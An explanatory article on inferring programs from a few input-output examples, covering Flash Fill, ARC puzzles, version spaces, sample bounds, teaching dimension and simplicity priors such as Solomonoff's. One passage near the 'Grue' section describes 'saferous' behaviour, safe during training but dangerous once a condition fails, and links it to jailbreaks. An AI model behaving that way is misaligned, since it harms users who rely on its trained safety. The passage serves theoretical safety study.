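# Inferring Programs from a Few Examples: Why Many Rules Fit and Which Ones Generalise

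## What does it mean to infer a program from examples?

Inferring a program from examples means working out a general procedure from a few examples of what it does. Each example pairs an input with the output that an unknown program gives for it. The learner, which may be a person, a search algorithm or a neural network, must then handle an input that was not among the examples. Researchers call this task program induction, inductive programming or programming by examples. It has an everyday use because many people who do not know programming can still show what they want done to two or three rows of a table. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, put the share of computer users who do not know programming at 99%.

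Inferring a program from a few examples is difficult because many programs fit those examples but give different outputs on new cases. Something other than the examples determines which of these programs a learner ends up with, and whether it is the one the person had in mind.

Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, is the best-known product of this research. A user types the desired result for a row or two, and Flash Fill finds a small program that completes the column. Gulwani and Jain give the example of a user who wants to extract the year from a column of bibliographic fragments. The first row reads "Missing page numbers, 1993", and the user types 1993. Both "extract the last number" and "extract the first number" produce that result, because the row contains only one number. The next row reads "64-67, 1995", where the first number is 64 and the last is 1995, so typing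 1995 there rules out the first-number program.

Both programs are consistent with the first row, meaning they reproduce every example shown so far. The intended rule is the program that produced the examples, or the one the person giving them had in mind. "First number" is a shortcut rule. It is consistent only because the first row happens to lack page numbers, and it fails on other rows. Even "last number" is a stand-in for the year, which is what the user wants, and it would fail on a row such as "1995, 12 pages".

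A learner can return only programs or functions in its hypothesis space, the set of those it can express. Flash Fill searches a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Gulwani and Jain give a simplified version with operations for extracting part of a string, joining strings and writing a fixed string. Even this small language includes a program that writes "1993" whatever the input, which is consistent with the first row but useless for the second. The version space is the set of members of the hypothesis space that are consistent with the examples so far. For a hypothesis space *H* and examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), it is the set of all *p* in *H* with p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every *i*. A further example can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it.

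The same problem arises in the picture puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, before and after some transformation, and the solver must produce the exact output grid for a new input. Most of the puzzles have one natural interpretation, but *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) reproduces one that has two. In this puzzle, blue lines run across the grid and some red boxes turn blue. The three demonstrations don't show whether a line must go through a box to change its colour or only touch it. The test grid contains a line that touches a box without going through it. The paper's neural network gave the "going through" answer on its first attempt and the "touching" answer on its second. Chollet had allowed three attempts per test grid, partly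 because a task might be "slightly ambiguous".

### Six strings and two rules

A smaller case lets a reader check everything by hand. The inputs are strings of four bits, the output is a single bit, and there are six examples:

0000→0, 1000→1, 0011→0, 1110→1, 0101→0, 1011→1

The rule "return the first bit" fits all six examples. So does parity, which returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. The two rules give the following answers on the ten remaining strings.

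| New input | First bit | Parity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0010 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0100 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1001 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1100 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1111 | 1 | 0 | no |

The two rules disagree on eight of the ten remaining strings. They agree exactly when the last three bits contain an even number of ones, because the first bit alone then determines the parity of the whole string. All six examples have that property, but only 0110 and 1101 have it among the remaining ten. Whichever rule the person did not mean is a shortcut that fits the examples only because they all happen to share this property.

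The six examples don't determine the output for 0100, because changing only that output in any function that fits them gives another function that fits equally well. Of the 1,024 consistent functions on four-bit strings, half therefore give 0 for 0100 and half give 1, and the same is true of every other unseen string. A learner that gave all these functions equal weight could repeat the examples but would have no basis for predicting anything else. When the number of possible inputs is unlimited, infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. To favour one prediction, a learner needs something beyond the examples, such as a language that can express only some of the functions, a preference for short programs, or the tendencies of its training method. This is called inductive bias, and Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that learners need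 it. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, express the bias as a prior, a weighting of the candidates before the learner has seen any examples.

### Programs, functions and direct predictions

A function is a bare pairing of inputs with outputs, and a program is a procedure that computes one. Parity on four bits is a single function. One program for it counts the ones and takes the remainder on division by two. Another flips a switch each time a 1 goes past, and a third stores all sixteen strings with their answers. No example can tell these three apart, because examples bear only on the function. (A table of just the six examples, a lookup table, is consistent as well, but it has no rule for 0100.)

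The distinction matters because many learners rank programs, while their users mostly care about the functions those programs compute. A language model, for instance, assigns probabilities to source code and may give very different probabilities to two programs that behave identically. Chan and Cotterell deal with this by grouping code that gives the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs and adding up the probabilities in each group.

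Some learners predict outputs without writing a program. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines two approaches and compares them on ARC. In induction, the learner first finds an explicit function *f* that reproduces the example outputs and then computes *f* on the new input. In transduction, the learner predicts the output directly from the examples and the new input. Given 0100, an inductive learner might write the parity program, run it and get 1. A transductive learner takes the six example pairs and 0100 and outputs 1 without producing a readable program.

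A learner that infers an explicit program can run it on the examples and discard it if it fails. A transductive learner, which predicts the output for a new input directly, has no comparable test but always gives some answer. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches by sampling many programs, keeping those that fit the examples, and falling back on direct prediction when none do. Fitting the examples doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, and about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the ARC examples still got the test output wrong.

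The same ambiguity arises in transduction. An answer of 1 for 0100 matches the parity rule and contradicts the first-bit rule, whether or not anything inside the learner resembles either rule. If a transductive learner's answers are stable, its answers to all ten unseen strings, presented one at a time, define a function that an observer can compare with the intended one.

Papers use the term "induction" differently. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on a competition to solve ARC, treats it as a synonym for "program synthesis". *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) uses "program induction" for the whole task of predicting what a hidden program will output on a new input, which a transductive system can also do. The narrower sense, in which induction means writing an explicit program, distinguishes inductive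 methods from transductive ones.

### Three standards of success

A learner can succeed by finding the intended rule, by agreeing with it on every input, or by agreeing with it on most inputs. Learners meet one of these standards but fail another more often than one might expect.

Whether a model has inferred the intended rule depends on how it reached its answer, which the output alone cannot show. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that this is hard to check on ARC-like benchmarks because they supply the correct grids but not the rules behind them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore had three 2025 AI models state a rule in words along with each output grid. They used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, and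 sorted the stated rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit.

Two of their cases illustrate the middle group. In one puzzle, the solver should output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their numerical codes and return the second smallest. The codes are arbitrary labels, but the rule fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right output. In another puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule removed the two smallest shapes, using the colour codes to break ties. This rule also fits every demonstration but fails on the test grid.

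When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the human rules, and the people worked from pictures. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. It stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the correct grid on only 29.2%.

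Agreement on most inputs is the more usual standard in machine learning, but it depends on how the inputs are distributed. Chan and Cotterell define the error of a function *f* as the probability that f(x) differs from the intended output when *x* is drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose the intended rule is parity and the learner returns the program "first bit". If all sixteen four-bit strings are equally likely, the error is 50%. If the strings instead come from a device that always sets the last bit so that the last three contain an even number of ones, the same program has zero error.

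Real systems show this dependence too. Du (2026), in *When Is Program Structure Required?*, scored string-replacement programs that Qwen3-8B wrote from examples. Programs from tasks that required a second replacement rule did worse than the others on uniformly drawn strings, but slightly better on strings where both intended rules applied. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) likewise states that a short rule that fits the training data has a good average-case guarantee on new data from the same source, but on data from elsewhere it may turn out to depend on a pattern peculiar to the training data.

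An advantage of this standard is that we can test for it. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes *m* independent random checks with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it passes 20 checks about 36% of the time, and it takes 90 checks to reduce that to below 1%.

Sixteen checks are enough to establish whether two programs agree on every four-bit string. Addition and text editing have infinitely many possible inputs, and no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same function. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Their correct procedure for adding binary numbers is a controller with eleven internal states that moves around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. They add three states that count the digits of the left-hand number as the controller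 scans it. If that number has at most three digits, the altered controller takes exactly the same steps as the correct one, however long the right-hand number is. At a fourth digit, it halts. Given 1111 + 1, it therefore leaves the grid unchanged, whereas the correct controller leaves 10000.

The two controllers make the same moves on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits, so even a learner that sees every move cannot tell them apart. The wrong adder therefore has zero error on any test that uses only numbers this short. Telling the two apart requires a longer number or a proof. Papazov and colleagues extracted explicit controllers from their trained networks and proved them equivalent to the correct procedures.

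Papazov and colleagues also describe a limit in principle on learning from input-output pairs, based on a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. Gold proved that no learner that revises its guess as more pairs arrive can be sure of eventually settling on a correct program for every computable function, even if it chooses the inputs itself. The theorem applies to the class of all computable functions, so a learner may still succeed with a narrower hypothesis space.

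## How many rules fit a handful of examples?

A function of four bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of sixteen strings, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. Each example on a new string fixes one output and removes half of the functions that still fit. Six examples therefore leave 1,024 functions, one for each way of filling in the ten missing outputs. The first-bit and parity functions are two of them. A seventh example would leave 512 functions, and a fifteenth would leave two.

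This halving doesn't help predict the outputs for strings outside the examples. If 0100 gives 1, for instance, 512 functions remain, of which 256 return 1 for 0010 and 256 return 0. A learner that gives them equal weight is as unsure about 0010 as before, and stays so until it sees 0010 as an example.

A cleverer learner does no better if all 1,024 functions are equally likely to be the intended one. A learner that returns parity gets an average of five of the ten unseen strings right. One of the 1,024 functions agrees with parity on all ten, 10 agree on nine, 45 agree on eight, and 252 agree on exactly five. The average is also five for a learner that returns the first bit, tosses a coin, or gives the opposite of parity on every unseen string. This is a small case of machine learning's no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on inputs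 it has not seen. Parity is a better guess than filling in the unseen outputs at random only if the people or processes that produce examples tend to use rules like parity.

Even a modest restriction on the possible rules lets some answers be inferred from others. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for partial orders on four items. A partial order ranks some pairs of items and may leave others unranked, like a list of tasks in which only some must come before others. Four items give twelve yes-or-no questions of the form "does *a* come before *b*?" and so 4,096 patterns of answers, but only 219 are partial orders. If all 4,096 were possible, eleven answers would never settle the twelfth. With only the 219 allowed, eleven answers settle it about 55% of the time, and six answers settle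 about 30% of the remaining questions. These inferences are possible because partial orders obey rules such as transitivity, which means that if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*.

### From functions to programs

Learners usually search through programs, and many programs can compute the same function. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) gives an example with arithmetic expressions built from *x*, 0, 1, addition and multiplication. The several thousand expressions nested up to three deep produce only a few dozen different patterns of output on the example inputs. For the examples 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16, the expressions x·x and x·(x·1) are equally good answers.

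Far more programs fit an example in spreadsheet systems because the choices within a program multiply. To extract "India" from "Mumbai, India", a program must specify where the substring starts and where it ends. The start could be the beginning of the second word, the end of the first space, or the end of the first comma and space. In *BlinkFill*, Singh (2016) counts more than 1,000 such descriptions for each position, so there are more than a million ways to extract this one word.

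Joining pieces of text multiplies the choices again. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to add "Mr." before each name in a column and gives one example, turning "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". More than ten million Flash Fill programs fit this example. Many of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from "Roger". Given "Simon", a program that copies the first letter in lower case would produce "Ms. Simon", and one that copies the last letter would produce "Mn. Simon". In *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples*, Singh and Gulwani (2012) used a richer language that can also look up values in tables. Across 50 tasks, typically between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ expressions in that language fitted the user's examples.

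When the language and the programs are small, researchers can list every candidate. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) does this for programs no longer than the intended one. For counting the lines in a file, 4 of the 47 possible programs fit the first example. For building a histogram from a list of numbers, 37 of 4,208 do.

Many of the programs that fit the examples can be correct. Every "Mr." program that writes the "r" as fixed text and copies the whole name is correct, and there are thousands of ways to describe "the whole name". Gulwani and Jain tested a system that chose at random among the consistent options at each step. On 640 spreadsheet tasks, it found a correct program 22% of the time after one example and 60% after two. These rates are much higher than one might expect from the number of consistent programs, but still too low for a tool that people rely on.

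In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) tracked how the number of programs consistent with the examples falls as more examples are added. The task was to join the first four words in a string with commas, so that "0E-E 2|u7kuZ85" becomes "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85". The inputs were random strings, and the program counts are upper limits.

| Examples seen | Consistent programs left |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
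| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 8 to 10 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

The second example removed all but about one program in 10²², while the fifth, ninth and tenth removed none. After two examples, the system returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because the first separator came after two characters in both strings. It still returned shortcut rules after nine examples.

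### How many random examples are enough?

The earlier formula for the chance of passing *m* random checks, (1 − ε)ᵐ, applies to a program that the learner fixed in advance. But program search chooses a program because it fits the examples, and with millions of candidates, a bad one may fit by luck. A 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, often called the Occam bound, accounts for this. Let *H* be a finite set of programs, fixed before the examples arrive, and call a program bad if its error is greater than ε.

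1. Any one bad program fits all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad programs, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in *H* that fits the examples has an error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

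Suppose *H* is the set of all programs of up to 20 bits. It contains 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 programs, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 14.56. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so the error is at most about 17.55/m. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 176 random examples. With five examples the bound is about 3.5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. It takes 18 examples to bring the bound below 1.

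The theorem covers the worst program that fits the examples, so a learner with a suitable inductive bias may still do well from five examples. Any guarantee for such a learner needs a further assumption about which rules people intend. The theorem also requires the examples to come from the same source as the inputs the program will later run on.

Program length matters here only because there are few short programs. Any other list of 2,097,150 programs would give the same bound, however long or strange the programs were, if the learner had fixed the list before seeing the examples. But if *H* contains every function on *n*-bit strings, the no-free-lunch problem returns, because ln|H| is then 2ⁿ · ln 2 and getting the bound below even 0.69 takes more examples than there are strings.

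A learner does not need to know the length of the intended program in advance. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound for a search that tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits. If the intended program has *L* symbols from an alphabet of size *A*, the error is at most (L · ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m. For a 20-bit program and the same confidence, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 236 examples, 60 more than when the length is known. The added computation is a bigger problem than the extra examples, because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with *L*.

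Wang and colleagues made the bound practical by applying it only after some examples had shrunk the version space. Before any examples, their language contains infinitely many programs, and after one example the bound still requires 2,018 more. Their system counts the programs that remain after several examples, then requests enough fresh examples to cover that smaller set. In the four-word task, 18 programs remained after twelve examples. For an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence, the formula gives (ln 18 + ln 50) / 0.05, or 137 further examples, for a total of 149.

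Across 16 tasks with 32 runs each, this method used about 197 examples on average and returned exactly the right program in 481 of 512 runs. The same search with four random examples was right in 176. Spreadsheet users will not type 197 examples, so a practical system must either rank the consistent programs well or get more information from each example.

### Well-chosen examples

A helpful teacher can choose examples that rule out the wrong candidates, rather than drawing them at random. A rule's teaching number is the size of the smallest set of examples that leaves it as the only consistent function in the hypothesis space. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns developed the teaching dimension in the 1990s, which is the largest teaching number of any rule in the space. If the space contains all 65,536 functions of four bits, every function has a teaching number of 16, because any of the 16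 input strings left out could have either output.

A smaller space of rules makes teaching much easier. Consider rules that pick some of the four positions and return 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd. There are sixteen such rules, including first bit (pick only position one) and parity (pick all four). The examples 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 identify any of them, since each shows whether one position is picked. Three examples are never enough, because each removes at most half of the rules that still fit.

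The six examples from the previous section narrow down the rules less than these four do. The example 1000→1 shows that position one counts, and 0011→0 and 0101→0 show that the other three positions either all count or none do. The remaining three examples rule out nothing more. Two rules are left, first bit and parity, and the example 0100 would decide between them.

Random examples can be far less efficient than chosen ones when the revealing input is rare. Consider the sixteen rules that each return 1 for a single four-bit string and 0 for all others. A teacher can convey any of these rules by showing the one string that gives 1. Random draws take sixteen attempts on average to hit that string, and more than a million if the strings have 20 bits. Achieving a low error rate on random strings can take much less evidence than identifying the rule exactly. With 20-bit strings, a learner that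 always returns 0 is wrong on fewer than one string in a million, even if it has never seen the string that gives 1.

### Why a richer language needs more examples

Adding a seventeenth rule, which always returns 0, raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 16. The new rule's teaching number is 16 because if any string is missing from the examples, the rule that returns 1 only for that string still fits.

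Enlarging a hypothesis space can never make a rule easier to identify. Ansari and colleagues prove this for partial orders, but it holds generally, because examples that rule out every alternative in a large space also rule out every alternative in any part of it. They also show that the teaching number, the fewest examples that identify a rule, can vary widely within one space. A complete ranking of ten items takes 9 well-chosen comparisons, whereas showing that no two of the items are ranked takes 90. If teacher and learner agree beforehand that unmentioned pairs are unranked, the second case needs no comparisons.

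Adding subtraction to Kudasov's arithmetic language sharply increases the number of rules that fit a few examples. Without subtraction, only four functions give 4 for the input 2: x², 2x, x + 2 and the constant 4. At 3 they give 9, 6, 5 and 4, so the examples 2→4 and 3→9 identify x². With subtraction, x² + (x − 2)(x − 3) also fits both examples, but it gives 18 at 4 instead of 16. Each further example rules out some such expressions, but multiplying the added term by another factor produces a new one that fits, so no finite set of examples identifies x² in the larger language.

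Every general-purpose programming language has this problem, because a programmer can take any correct program and add an exception for an untested input. If the size of the programs is limited, they compute only finitely many functions, and a finite set of inputs is enough to tell those functions apart. But *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a learner can't always calculate how long those inputs must be. An algorithm can compute a limit on the necessary input length from the size of the programs only if another algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the language are equivalent, which is impossible for general-purpose languages.

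Practical systems face a milder form of this trade-off. Singh and Gulwani point out that a more expressive language can handle more of a user's tasks but requires more examples for each. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of allowing "if" statements. For one target program that needed none, 213 random examples were enough to guarantee a program without conditions. The same target required about 1,300 examples to guarantee a program with one condition and about 2,400 to guarantee one with two.

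### Choosing examples in practice

The way examples are generated can affect how often more than one program fits them. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (2019) compares methods of making example sets for list-processing programs. A search found a different program, no longer than the intended one, that fitted the same examples for 15% of the sets from a method that restricted inputs to valid ranges, compared with 4% from a method that aimed for variety in the program's behaviour. In a set of only five lists, for instance, the largest number may be at the same position every time, so "return the maximum" and "return the item at that position" both fit.

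A learner can also infer something from the fact that someone chose the examples. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) contrasts a literal learner, which gives every consistent program equal probability, with a pragmatic one. The pragmatic learner assumes the user favours examples that would lead a literal learner towards the intended program.

Suppose the seventeen rules above are equally likely at first and the user shows that 0000 gives 0. Sixteen rules still fit, so a literal learner gives "always 0" a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. A pragmatic learner also considers that a user with one of the other rules in mind would probably have shown the string that gives 1. Applying the paper's formula for how users choose examples raises the probability of "always 0" to about 11%. If the learner knew that the user always picked the most revealing example,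 this one example would be enough to identify the rule.

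## What makes one program simpler than another?

A learner that has to choose between first bit and parity could pick the simpler rule, and the usual measure of simplicity is program length. Let `x` be a four-bit number. In Python, `x>>3` returns the first bit by dropping the other three, and `x.bit_count()%2` returns the parity. The first program has 4 characters and the second has 15. In Verilog, a language for designing chips, the first bit is also `x>>3`, but parity has a built-in symbol and is just `^x`. The shortest program that fits the six examples therefore computes the first bit in Python and parity in Verilog.

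The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed universal language. A language is universal if it can express an interpreter for every other programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every computable function *f*,

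|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c.

The proof puts an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for *f*. Together they form a U program for *f*, and the interpreter's length does not depend on *f*. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Partly for this reason, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the resulting measure of simplicity "essentially objective".

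With only a few examples, however, the constant can be larger than the lengths being compared. Suppose *c* is 100 and the learner has seen sixty examples with yes-or-no answers. Writing out the answers takes about 60 bits, so any two rules shorter than this list differ in length by less than 60 bits. Say rule A takes 20 bits in U and rule B takes 50. The theorem allows A to take 120 bits in V while B still takes 50, which reverses their order. The answers to the six examples on four-bit strings take only six bits, so the theorem is even less help there.

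Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that once two languages are fixed, the complexity per symbol of a growing data sequence converges to the same value in both, but if the data are fixed first, someone can choose languages that make the gap in complexity as large as they like. For instance, a designer could add a one-character command for parity, or for any other function, to Python, and the new language would still be universal.

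### The shortest program and the greatest total weight

Program length also gives a prior. Suppose a computer reads its program from a series of coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and each further bit halves the weight. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives a function the combined weight of all its programs:

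w(f) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program *p* that computes *f*.

Solomonoff worked with sequences, adding up the weights of the programs whose output begins with the data seen so far. In either form, the learner discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts using the weights of the rest.

The function with the most weight does not always have the shortest program. Suppose only two functions fit the examples. Function A has one 10-bit program, and function B has four 11-bit programs. A's weight is 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, while B's is 4 × 2^(−11), or 1/512. A learner that returns the shortest program chooses A, but one that uses Solomonoff's prior gives B a probability of two thirds. As Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the prior gives a function more weight if it has short programs or many programs.

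For a single finite output, the two rankings are close. Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that the total weight of an output is at most a constant times the weight of its shortest program. This constant, too, can outweigh a difference of one bit, and Sterkenburg notes that for growing sequences the two measures don't agree even up to a constant. In languages that are not universal, the link can be much weaker. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes simple patterns that random inputs rarely produce. In one test, predictions based on complexity were only 63% accurate for a finite-state transducer, a device with fixed memory that turns one string into another.

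Solomonoff's prior guarantees a limit on the learner's total prediction loss. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ P bits, where *P* is the probability the learner gave to the correct output. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 gives no loss. If the intended rule has weight *w*, it alone contributes *w* to the learner's probability for the whole series of correct outputs, so that probability is at least *w*. The total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits, however many examples follow. For a rule with a 20-bit program, that is at most 20 bits.

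This derivation does not require short programs to have the most weight. A prior that gave the same rule a weight of 1/2 would limit the loss to one bit, even if the rule's shortest program were very long. Sterkenburg similarly argues that the prior's ability to eventually learn every computable pattern depends on giving each one some weight, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

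### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that simplicity depends on vocabulary. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is already observed and green, or not yet observed and blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. Green seems simpler to us because we have to mention observation to define grue. A speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (observed and blue, or unobserved and green) would have to define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", so for that speaker green would be the more complicated idea.

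First bit and parity are related in the same way. A string is odd-tailed if its last three bits contain an odd number of ones. Parity is the first bit flipped for odd-tailed strings, and the first bit is parity flipped for those same strings. None of the six examples is odd-tailed, just as all the emeralds in the evidence have been observed. A language that takes either rule as basic needs an extra clause about tails to define the other.

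Neth applies Goodman's argument to Solomonoff's prior. After ten zeros, one would expect another zero, and in Python, a two-line program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, which has different basic operations, the program that switches to ones is shorter. Both machines are equally good under Solomonoff's theory, so the theory doesn't favour either prediction.

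Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example from AI safety. Suppose developers train a system on safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but fails once people use the system. Behaviour is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The training responses then fit saferous behaviour as well as they fit safe behaviour. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, introduce a condition of this kind.

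### Where could a preferred vocabulary come from?

The most direct reply to Goodman is that some vocabularies are natural and others contrived. Neth objects that Solomonoff's theory gives no principle for telling them apart. Sterkenburg adds that arguing for one machine over another looks very much like arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection is less serious for programming by examples than for science. When a spreadsheet user has a rule in mind, the best vocabulary is the one that user thinks in, and designers can find out what it is, whereas scientists studying emeralds have no user to consult. Flash Fill's operations on parts of strings are a guess about how its users think, and designers can correct that guess with experience.

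Another reply is that the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough data, because any two Solomonoff priors almost surely approach the same predictions as a sequence grows. This doesn't help a learner who has seen only six examples. A second objection is that nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will ever produce an output. Its defenders answer that a learner can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program runs. Neth shows that this answer conflicts with the appeal to convergence.

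Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that exposes a problem with these approximations. For any computable prior, we can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating which next bit is less likely under the prior and writing that bit down. The sequence is computable, but the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable sequence. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and their predictions may then differ forever. Neth concludes that defenders of the prior can have guaranteed convergence or a usable method, but not both.

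A learner might instead take its vocabulary from earlier tasks. If previous users wanted first bit far more often than parity, first bit is a sensible guess for the next user. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this assumes the next task will resemble the earlier ones. Without that assumption, the no-free-lunch result applies to whole tasks as it does to single examples. Suppose every possible series of functions on four-bit strings is equally likely at the start. Even after a learner has identified the intended function in each of a thousand tasks, all 65,536 functions are still equally likely for the next one.

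Evolution, too, produces creatures that generalise only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survive a day only if they return that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common in the original population, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

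Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length relative to what the learner can already look up, rather than searching for an absolute measure of simplicity. *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can retrieve it with a short command, and three words are enough to specify it to someone who has memorised it. In their version of Solomonoff's prior, every program can consult a store of background information *q*, such as a snapshot of the web. If *q* contains a Python interpreter, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of including the interpreter itself.

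They compare this learner with any rival predictor, using the same cost in bits as before. On any data *x*,

learner's cost − rival's cost ≤ I(rival : x, given q) + a constant.

The first term on the right is the number of bits that the rival's code would save in describing *x* to someone who already has *q*. A rival can beat the learner by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from *q*. A second theorem shows that no short program, even a randomised one, can reliably create such information.

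Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4, 8 and 11 for those same inputs. The rule f₁(x) = x fits these examples. With arithmetic modulo 19, so does f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but it gives 9 for the input 0, where f₁ gives 0. The rule f₁ is simpler in the sense that a learner could settle on it after the first example, whereas to single out f₂ before seeing all three, the learner would need information equivalent to the examples themselves.

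This is a good reason for people to start with f₁, but it doesn't show that f₁ is correct. The theorem holds for every *q*, so a learner whose background knowledge made f₂ or grue easy to express would have the same guarantee. The guarantee is also only relative, because the learner and all its realistic rivals may predict badly. It applies to the loss in bits, not to the number of wrong predictions. The constant also remains, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a suitable reference machine keeps it small.

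### Running time, circuit size and sensitivity

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. Levin proposed a measure that does, the minimum over all programs that fit of

ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p),

where t(p) is the number of steps the program takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps scores 60, while a 35-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps scores 45. The first is simpler by length and the second by Levin's measure. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, similarly gives slow programs less weight.

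Counting running time as part of a program's complexity makes the search possible in principle. A learner can run all programs in parallel, giving each ℓ-bit program about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. A 20-bit program then gets about a millionth of the time, so finding it takes roughly a million times as long as running it alone.

Two other measures apply to functions of bits. Circuit size is the smallest number of logic gates that can compute the function. Sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output, averaged over all inputs. The table compares three functions of 20-bit strings. The last is a typical function among all possible ones, so it has no description much shorter than the full list of its 2²⁰ outputs.

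| Measure | First bit | Parity | Typical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in Python | 5 characters | 15 characters | about 130,000 characters |
| Length in Verilog | 5 characters | 2 characters | about 130,000 characters |
| Circuit size (two-input gates) | 0 | 19 | more than 40,000 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 20 | about 10 |

Parity is far simpler than the typical function by program length or circuit size, but twice as complex by sensitivity. Flipping any input bit always changes the parity, but changes the typical function's output only about half the time. Sensitivity matters for neural networks because they tend to learn low-sensitivity functions more easily. A network's simplicity can also be measured by its weight norm, which *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates to program length for one class of networks.

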